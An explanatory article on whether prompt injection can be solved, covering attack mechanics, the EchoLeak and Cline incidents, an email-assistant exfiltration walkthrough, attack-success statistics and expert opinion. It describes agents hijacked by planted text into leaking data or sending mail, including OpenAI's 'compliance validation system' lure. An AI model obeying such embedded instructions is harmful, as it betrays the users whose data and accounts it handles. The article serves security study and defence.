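# Is Prompt Injection a Solved Problem? Expert Views, Research Directions and the Case for Long-Term Research

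## What prompt injection is and how it works

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker gets text into the model's input that overrides what the developer or user asked for. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has ranked prompt injection first among the risks to such applications in every edition of its list since 2023 (Damianakis and Psounis, *SoK*, 2026).

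The weakness arises because these applications combine the developer's standing instructions with the material for each task and give the model both as one piece of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiting tool. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the program supplies each candidate's CV. A candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it may get an interview, because the model follows the line instead of just assessing it. The developer's instructions and the recruiter's requests are privileged input, which the system should obey, while the CV is untrusted content, which the system may use only as information.

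### Where the name came from

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the request and write something else. The model did so, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

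Within the week, users were attacking a live product. A recruitment start-up had put a GPT-3 bot on Twitter to answer posts about remote work, and users got it to threaten the president. Willison (2022) pointed out in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that the attack required no programming, so anyone who could write a sentence could attempt it.

Willison named the problem, but others had found it earlier. The security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made the report public on 22 September, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) credits Jon Cefalu with the May report to OpenAI and Goodside with the first publication.

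### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Damianakis and Psounis divide a model's input into the developer's prompt, the user's message and a set of data segments, which can be documents, web pages, tool results or stored memories. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and puts the hostile text in their own message, as when a customer gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text is in the data, as in the CV example, and its author may have no access to the system.

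Indirect injection is the more worrying form, since the victim is a user who has done nothing unusual. The attacker also doesn't need a particular target and can leave the text on a public page and wait for a model to read it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement showing that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party, which excludes direct injection.

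A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its own safety training. It differs from prompt injection, which tries to override a developer's or user's instructions, though a single text can do both. In the "grandma" exploit, a user gets forbidden material from a model by asking it to play a grandmother. If the model has no developer's prompt, this is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override. A user who gets a translation tool to write computer code has injected a prompt without jailbreaking the model, because writing code breaks the developer's rules for that tool but is not forbidden by safety training.

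People use the term more loosely than this. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. The difference matters to anyone buying a defence, since a filter that catches requests for dangerous material may miss an email containing an ordinary-looking request for last month's invoices.

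### One attack on an email assistant

Suppose a company offers an assistant that can access its users' mailboxes. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that let it act. It has one tool for fetching messages and another for sending them. A user asks for a summary of the day's mail. One of the messages is from an attacker and looks like routine business, except for a request that whoever is handling the mailbox forward certain material to an outside address.

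Before the model can process any of this, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The messages from the different parties end up in one list. OpenAI's code library for its Harmony message format, for instance, takes the system, developer and user messages and renders them as a single run of tokens. To preserve the information about who wrote what, the software inserts role tags, markers that give the source of the text after them. OpenAI ranks the roles for cases of conflict, with system first, then developer, user, assistant (the model itself) and tool last. For the email assistant the list looks like this:

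| Part of the input | Who wrote it | Role tag | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The developer | System or developer | Obey |
| Request for a summary | The user | User | Obey, within the developer's rules |
| Call to the mail-fetching tool | The model | Assistant | The model's own earlier output |
| Text of the messages | Anyone who has the address | Tool | Use as information only |

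In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) sum up the last row by saying that tool outputs "should inform but not command".

The model then works out the next token. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, the step that carries information from one token to another is attention. For each token the model calculates three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position *i*, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including *i*, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In the basic form of attention, the weight that token *j* receives is

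weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*n*) / Σ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*n*), with the sum over all *m* ≤ *i*,

where *n* is the length of the query and key lists. The exponential is never zero, so every earlier token gets some weight, however small. The model repeats the operation through many layers.

A role tag enters this calculation as one more token. It can change how the model represents the words after it, and developers can train a model to give instructions inside a tool message very little effect. But the formula has no term for who is entitled to give orders. As David C puts it, inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". A developer can't set the weight of the email to zero either, because a summary has to depend on the text it summarises. Damianakis and Psounis observe that any token in the input can in principle influence the model's next action, which makes the technology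 both useful and open to attack. Role tags therefore work only as well as the model has learned to follow them, and controlled measurements have found that widely used models do so unreliably.

The model next produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and the details to pass to it. Ordinary software picks out the call and runs it. The assistant's first call, to fetch the mail, was legitimate. Once the messages are in the list, the attacker's passage can influence what the model produces next. If that influence is strong enough, the model produces a call to the sending tool with the attacker's address filled in. The software sends the mail because the call is well formed and doesn't record which sentence of the input caused it.

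OpenAI warns that a very broad instruction, such as asking an agent to go through the user's email and do whatever is needed, makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. Forwarding a document could plausibly be part of that job, but it is clearly not part of writing a summary.

### How tools turn a wrong answer into a harmful action

When Goodside's sentence took over the translation, it produced one silly line that only he saw. An injection can do more harm when the model has tools. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can make the model use any tool it has, so the impact of an injection is the worst that someone could do with direct access to those tools. If an assistant can only read mail, an attacker can expose what the mail says. If it can also send or delete mail, the attacker can impersonate the user or destroy records.

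EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their own mail and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, built a working demonstration in which one email was enough to extract confidential data, and reported it privately to Microsoft. The flaw is publicly registered as CVE-2025-32711.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions worded as if they were meant for the employee, who does not have to open it. The attack begins when the employee later asks Copilot about something the email mentions, such as the onboarding of new staff (SecurityWeek, *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Copilot searches for relevant material, finds the email and adds it to the model's input beside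 the internal documents. The model then writes an answer that includes a web address with confidential details in it, and the employee's software automatically contacts that address while displaying the answer. The attack got past a classifier for detecting injections, a filter for removing outside links and a browser policy that restricts which sites a page may contact.

Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot had no tool for sending email on its own. But it could read private material, and the program that displayed its answers would load images from the internet. Together, these abilities could send data out as effectively as a dedicated tool. Willison's rule of thumb is that a system is open to data theft if it combines private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Developers may not notice that they have given a system a way to communicate externally.

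The GCVE (2025) record of the flaw lists two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organisations judged that the attack is easy to carry out and requires no action by the victim, but Microsoft gave the higher score because it counted effects beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing actual data theft in a production system, but Aim Labs carried out that theft as a demonstration. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation. EchoLeak is good evidence that an outsider could have stolen data from a well-defended product by email, but it doesn't show how often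 such thefts happen.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

A claim that a system resists prompt injection needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can see, control and try, and what counts as success. For EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral assume an outsider who can email the organisation but cannot query Copilot, and a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. The attacker succeeds by obtaining internal information. Damianakis and Psounis assume an attacker who knows what kind of application they are attacking but not the exact wording of the developer's prompt. The choice of threat model can decide the result, because a defence that stops a stranger who can send only one email may fail against someone who has bought the same product and can test attacks on it for a month.

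Researchers usually measure prompt injection by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal. Ye and colleagues, for example, asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a local file of secrets. They ran 100 attacks and counted an attack as successful if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time against most of the OpenAI models they tested, and 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model. Researchers report a rate because a model's output involves chance, so the same text can fail on one run and work on the next.

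A low success rate per attempt can mislead because an attacker may try as often as they like. In two public competitions whose entries Damianakis and Psounis collected, only about 2% of the distinct attack texts achieved their objective. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. It therefore matters whether a published figure is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

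How the attacker chose the texts matters even more. Many evaluations run a fixed list of known attacks, and a defence can do well by blocking only what is on the list. No evaluation can test every possible text, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ texts of 50 tokens. An adaptive attack is designed, or repeatedly revised, to beat the particular defence under test. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes how a team of 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences this way. In one method, a second language model attacked the defended system, received its responses and tried again, over 32 sessions of five rounds each. Against a filter called PIGuard, fixed attacks had a success rate of 0%, but automated adaptive attacks had a rate of 71%, the lowest for any of the 12 defences. For most of the others, the rate was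 above 90%.

The remaining measure is utility, the share of legitimate tasks that a system still completes with a defence in place. An email assistant that discards every message from outside the company would be immune to EchoLeak, but it couldn't help with emails from customers. Microsoft's patches reduced utility in a milder way. According to Reddy and Gujral, they reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts, so it may now miss an email that would have answered the user's question.

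## What it would mean to solve it

People who disagree about whether prompt injection is solved often mean different things by "solved". Four standards are in common use, and evidence that meets one may not meet another.

| Standard | Claim | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Untrusted content can never act as an instruction | An account of the mechanism showing that no input can cross the boundary |
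| Scoped guarantee | An attacker with stated powers cannot cause stated actions | A proof, plus checks that the deployed software satisfies the proof's assumptions |
| Negligible success rate | Attacks can succeed, but too rarely to matter | Tests with adaptive attacks, over as many attempts as a real attacker could make |
| Managed risk | Attacks will sometimes succeed, and the organisation can bear the consequences | Records of incidents and losses, and a tolerable worst case |

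Security engineers tend to have elimination in mind, because they have a fix of that kind for SQL injection.

### How parameterised queries stop SQL injection

Suppose a website looks up a customer's balance by sending its database a query in SQL, the language that most databases use. In the vulnerable version, the program pastes whatever the customer typed into the text of the query. If the customer types `tom`, the database receives:

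`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

An attacker types `tom' or '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after "tom" closes the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. It now returns every row where the name is tom or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the attacker gets every customer's balance.

A parameterised query sends the command and the value separately. PostgreSQL's *Message Flow*, part of the manual for a widely used database, sets out the steps:

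1. **Parse.** The program sends the query with a placeholder where the name belongs, as in `WHERE user_name = $1`. The database works out the structure of the command, which here is a comparison with one missing value. It rejects any text that contains more than one statement.
2. **Bind.** The program sends the value in a separate message, and the database assigns it to the placeholder.
3. **Execute.** The database runs the completed statement.

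The attacker's text arrives only at the second step, after the database has fixed the structure of the command. As OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains, the database then looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1`. The value may still affect how the database runs the search, since PostgreSQL typically plans the query at the bind step, but it can't change the query's structure. This is true of every possible string, so nobody has to test attacks to establish it.

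Parameterised queries have limits. A placeholder can't stand for a table name, column name or sort order, so OWASP advises developers to check those against a list of permitted choices. A parameterised query also doesn't check whether the user is entitled to use the value they supply. If an attacker enters someone else's account number, the query is still valid, and the database will return that person's balance unless another control prevents it. A perfect equivalent for language models would leave a similar gap. An assistant that never obeyed instructions in an email could still act on false information in one, for example by paying a forged invoice after the user asked it to pay whatever was due.

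### The NCSC's argument

In his post of 8 December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. He compares SQL injection with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in a visitor's browser, and buffer overflows, in which input spills into parts of memory that control the program. In all three, a machine executes data as instructions. Engineers could fix them because data and instructions are inherently different in those systems, so a fix only has to enforce the difference.

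A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because it puts everything through the same next-token calculation. Developers can try to detect injections, train the model to prioritize real instructions, or mark which text is data. David C argues that all these methods try to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

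Role tags mark where the untrusted text begins, but they don't separate it from instructions the way a placeholder does in a database query. A database finishes interpreting the command before it receives the value, whereas a model interprets the tags, the instructions and the email in one calculation. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace the problem to natural language's lack of a formal grammar. SQL has one, so a parser can separate code from data mechanically. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

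David C mostly writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, but at one point he argues that the risk "can't be mitigated". The weaker claim is better supported, because his argument describes how current models work and doesn't show that no model could ever keep instructions and data apart.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The idea of a confused deputy is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which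 was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Checking file names didn't help, because some users might have good reason to write to that directory and the list of sensitive files would keep changing. The engineers then added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

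Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler has its own for the statistics file. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler. Confused deputy attacks can also be defined precisely enough to study mathematically. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define what it means for a program to be free of them.

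An email assistant is in a similar position to the compiler. It has the user's authority to send mail, but an attacker's message can supply the address and the content. The compiler's programmers could rewrite it to specify which authority each request relied on. A model's developers have no equally dependable way to do this, because the model generates its tool call from all of its input together.

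Hardy's solution, however, restricted what a user's request could make the compiler do, so the compiler didn't have to recognise a suspicious file name. Developers can restrict a model's tools in a similar way. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that followed this rule while processing a stranger's email would have no access to the tool for sending the user's files, so it couldn't send them even if the email confused it.

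### Which standards the argument rules out

The NCSC makes a strong case that prompt injection can't be eliminated with current models. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* adds that most authorities think the only way to avoid these attacks is to stop using language models. That may be true if "avoid" means "eliminate", but it doesn't follow for the other standards.

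A scoped guarantee can hold even if the model follows every injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind such guarantees: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The surrounding software, not the model, has to enforce this.

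Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves a result of this kind with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In one example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number and then reads the message, which contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. In the protected version, the software withdraws the web-fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still try to fetch the address, but the software blocks the request, so the attacker receives nothing.

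Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same software controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing that the attacker couldn't have learned from the imaginary one. Suppose Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing extra, since the attacker could have asked for a meeting. If it also obtains a password reset code, it does reveal something extra, so the agent is not secure. Dongol proves that withdrawing every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, makes any plan secure in this sense. The theorem holds regardless of how well the model resists injections, but it assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.

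The guarantee is narrower than "prompt injection is solved" would suggest. Dongol excludes attacks that make an agent do something harmful without leaking data. He also excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, and agents whose model chooses every call as it goes. That last exclusion covers many of the flexible agents people most want to use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of models.

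Security restrictions can also make an agent less useful. If the software withdraws the sending tool when the agent reads an email, the agent can't reply to that email. Dongol points out that software that denies every call would pass his security test, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job. However, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a modest loss of utility for an agent that tracks where its data came from and enforces rules on how that data may be used.

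The argument doesn't rule out a negligible success rate either. Without a built-in boundary, an attack could succeed, but we can't infer from this how often attacks will. David C does give a reason to doubt filters that block known phrases, which is that an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

David C recommends managing the risk. The usual comparison is with phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving away passwords or money, and OpenAI makes a similar comparison with scams. Organisations haven't eliminated phishing, but they still use email because they can limit and recover from most of the damage. For language models, David C advises developers to restrict tools with ordinary software and to log what the system does. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because they may come from an attacker who is still refining an attack. If an organisation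 can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may not be suitable for a language model. Whether a model meets this standard therefore depends on its use, and the same model could meet it when summarising public reports but not when approving payments.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A negligible success rate is harder to achieve than it sounds. The earlier calculation for a 2% success rate works for any rate. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the probability of at least one success is

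1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If attempts are independent, a defence that stops 99% of them gives an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Keeping that chance below 1% over 1,000 tries requires a success rate per try of about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. An attacker can make 1,000 tries by sending the same email to 1,000 employees.

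Showing that a system meets this target is also difficult. If testers run *m* independent attacks and none succeeds, they can rule out a true success rate of *p* with 95% confidence only when (1 − *p*)ᵐ is below 5%. For a rate of 0.001%, that requires about 300,000 attacks, all unsuccessful. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like the ones they tried.

### Why real attempts are not independent

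The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Real attacks break both assumptions, with opposite effects on the result.

Differences between targets make the average rise more slowly than the formula predicts. If one task in 100 falls to every attack and the other 99 never do, the success rate is 1% after one attempt per task and still 1% after 100, although the formula gives 63%. NIST, the US standards agency, reports a less extreme case in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff tried to make agents running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, and repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have been almost 100%. For the later Claude Opus 4.5, Narisetty and colleagues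 cite success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63.0% after 100. The formula would give about 38% after 10 and 99% after 100.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the pattern using data on jailbreaks. For each harmful request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests rose more slowly, because a few very resistant requests accounted for more and more of the remaining failures. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They assume that success probabilities vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large *N*, the average success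 rate after *N* attempts is then approximately

1 − *C* · *N*^(−α),

where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests are very resistant, so the average rises slowly. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example, the average success rate is about 9% after one attempt, 74% after 100 and 89% after 1,000. If every request had the same 9% chance, it would be over 99.9% after 100.

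A ranking based on single attempts can therefore be wrong. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one jailbreak method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so *p* rises as the attack goes on. When NIST's staff and the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks for the same Claude model, the success rate went from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. A calculation based on the 11% figure would have badly underestimated how likely a single tailored attempt was to succeed. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they weren't designed for. A successful text can therefore be reused against many victims, which the probability of "at least one success" doesn't measure.

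Some testers repeat the same attempt without noticing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a jailbreak experiment in which 100 attempts used the same text against a model set to give the same answer each time. Those runs were closer to one attempt than to 100. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced, so that readers can tell whether a low attack success rate reflects a strong defence or a repetitive test.

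The formula therefore usually gives too high an average for an attacker who repeats a fixed set of attacks, but it can give one that is much too low for an attacker who learns from each failure.

### Average reliability and security against an opponent

Ordinary reliability is an average over the inputs a system receives in normal use. If *P*(*x*) is how often input *x* turns up and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the system fails on it, the failure rate is the sum of *P*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) over all inputs. A rare input hardly affects the total, even if the system always fails on it.

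Security depends on the largest *f*(*x*) among the inputs that an attacker can find and send. Suppose an assistant works perfectly except on one odd phrasing that turns up in one email in a billion. In ordinary office use it would be extremely reliable, but an attacker who discovered the phrasing would put it in every email, and the assistant would fail every time.

This explains the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in the tests of 12 defences that Willison described. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports those tests in full. One defence labels the input so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks, which searched for each defence's weaknesses, succeeded more than 95% of the time.

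Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much that costs. That is the right test for a claim that attacks almost never succeed. If the goal is to manage risk, cost matters too, since a thief has little reason to spend more on an attack than the stolen data is worth. So does the harm from each successful attack. NIST's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom, and a single average success rate gives them all equal weight.

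## What security experts say

No one appears to have published a survey or Delphi study of security experts on whether a transformer could reliably keep instructions and data apart. The evidence on expert opinion consists of an informal poll about a different question, a vote on which risks matter most, and public statements by companies and individuals.

A Delphi study would suit the question. The organisers question a panel of experts over several anonymous rounds, showing them their combined answers after each one, until the experts agree or it becomes clear that they won't. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) offers as a model a three-round study in which 20 practitioners agreed on defences against social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access or information. Readers need to know who counted as an expert, how many dropped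 out, when the organisers had planned to stop and how they measured agreement. Even then, the experts could agree and still be wrong. Recruiting a panel may also be difficult. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports that researchers sometimes delay or abandon security surveys because too few experts respond.

### The ICLR 2025 poll

The closest thing to a survey is a poll taken at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski, 2025) lists 22 researchers whom Jagielski asked for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. According to its headings, 12 people named malicious code, 11 data theft, five widespread influence on people's opinions and decisions, three direct financial loss and one self-driving cars. Some people gave several answers. The names listed under the headings give slightly different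 counts, with 11 for malicious code, including Jagielski himself, and 12 for data theft.

In the malicious code scenario, a coding agent reads an untrusted file from the internet, the file makes it write harmful code, and the user accepts the result. Jagielski found this the most worrying outcome because people already trusted coding agents to install software and write long programs. A couple of participants disagreed, arguing that most coding agents work within a single trusted codebase and that an insider who wanted to add malicious code could simply write it.

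A similar attack happened in February 2026, after the period the poll covered. The makers of Cline, a coding agent, used a language model to sort incoming bug reports. Willison describes how an instruction in a report's title could make the model install an attacker's package, which could then access the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. The company was slow to act on a researcher's private warning, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version that installed another AI agent on users' machines but did nothing more dangerous.

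Five participants thought prompt injection would not be very harmful in 2025. Javier Rando expected attackers to find easier and more profitable methods. Yiming Zhang doubted that people would give agents enough access for an injection to do much harm, and guessed that damages would be under $10 million by the end of the year. Juliette Pluto predicted that no indirect injection in the wild would be reported in two major publications. Four of the five also expected attacks involving malicious code or data theft, but they did not expect a disaster.

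The poll doesn't measure whether respondents thought prompt injection could be solved. Their answers depended on defences, but also on where companies would deploy models, how much people would trust those models, whether attackers would try and what counts as "worst". Someone who expected a complete solution in 2027 could have given the same answer as someone who thought a solution was impossible.

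Jagielski remembered only one person mentioning defences, Edoardo Debenedetti, who was first author on a paper about one. Jagielski suggested that the others might not have mentioned them because they implicitly believed no "bulletproof solution" would arrive that year. But he also pointed out that the worst attack of the year would probably hit a poorly defended system, so even a perfect defence on one product needn't have changed anyone's answer. He planned a follow-up for the end of 2025 but doesn't appear to have published one.

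### OWASP's vote

Many more people contributed to the new edition of OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, published on 4 August 2026. Practitioners again put prompt injection first. According to Cyber Security News, the project weighted their votes at about 75% and data on real incidents at about 25%. It collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

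The votes and the incident data gave very different results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injections, so few clear cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the low count would also fit Rando and Pluto's view that attackers have easier options, and the incident data aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

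The vote also ranks risks by importance, not by whether anyone can remove them. SQL injection remained a serious risk long after engineers knew how to prevent it. OWASP's advice is more informative here than its ranking. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

### Impossible, or impossible so far

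Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and well-known security writer, has made one of the most pessimistic statements. He wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case", but added that developers were getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

Schneier had given some of his reasoning in an earlier essay with Barath Raghavan, which Willison (2025) quoted. Like the NCSC, they started from the model's lack of a built-in boundary, and then considered the usual remedies. If developers put delimiters around untrusted text, attackers will include delimiters too. If they train the model to rank instructions by authority, attackers will claim a higher authority. Adding a separate model gives attackers a second target.

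Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *SecPO*, a paper on training models to resist injections, that a well-written software library can prevent untrusted text from closing its own role tag and opening a more privileged one. An attacker can still write text that merely resembles a tag, which may fool the model unless it has learned to ignore such imitations.

In the comments below Schneier's post, a reader challenged his claim, arguing that the supporting paper was about jailbreaks and didn't prove anything fundamental about prompt injection. The reader accepted that models that process one undifferentiated stream of tokens might always confuse some of them, but thought other architectures were possible. The objection is fair, because Schneier and Raghavan's argument, like the NCSC's, applies only to models as they work now.

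Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a prompt injection competition that collected over 600,000 attacks. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he argues that every transformer-based model is vulnerable, and that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". Programmers who fix an ordinary bug can be almost certain that it is gone, but he thinks those who try to fix a model's behaviour can be almost certain that the problem remains. He doesn't extend this to all future systems, since he finds alternative architectures "somewhat promising".

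Schulhoff thinks prompt injection is no concern for 99% of companies' applications, because a chatbot without access to private data or tools can do little harm. But he does worry about agents, such as an email assistant that must both read and send messages.

Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor at the security company Pillar Security, told the Infosecurity Europe conference that prompt injection was still an unsolved architectural problem. He blamed the same missing boundary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), and recommended rapid monitoring and containment until models and the software that runs them can enforce one. In a passage that Willison quotes, Ye and colleagues predict "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve "genuine role perception".

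Willison started from a similar position in September 2022. He knew of no reliable defence, but he hoped that AI companies would find a way to separate instructions from user input, and he wanted formal research to prove that it worked. He also pointed out that a developer who had secured a prompt would have to start again with each new model, because nobody could tell what new weaknesses the model had.

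### OpenAI's comparison with scams

OpenAI has been more explicit than most companies about the limits of its defences. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) says that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's own automated attacker got the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. The company said the nature of the problem made firm guarantees "challenging" and that it expected to work on it for years. But it was optimistic about making attacks harder and more expensive, and hoped users would eventually trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague.

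OpenAI developed the comparison further in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), which describes an email that looks like routine correspondence about a company restructuring. In the email, the attacker tells the reader's AI assistant that it has full authorisation to send an employee's details to a "compliance validation system", which the attacker controls. In tests, this worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. According to OpenAI, filters usually miss attacks like this because detecting them is as difficult as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

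OpenAI therefore recommends treating an agent like a human customer support worker. A worker who can issue refunds will sometimes believe a false story, so the employer's software limits how much they can refund. Similarly, when OpenAI detects that ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transmission or asks the user to confirm it. In the same post, OpenAI predicts that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a person, although using such a model might cost too much for some applications.

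The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. People can learn to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can fix its models. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

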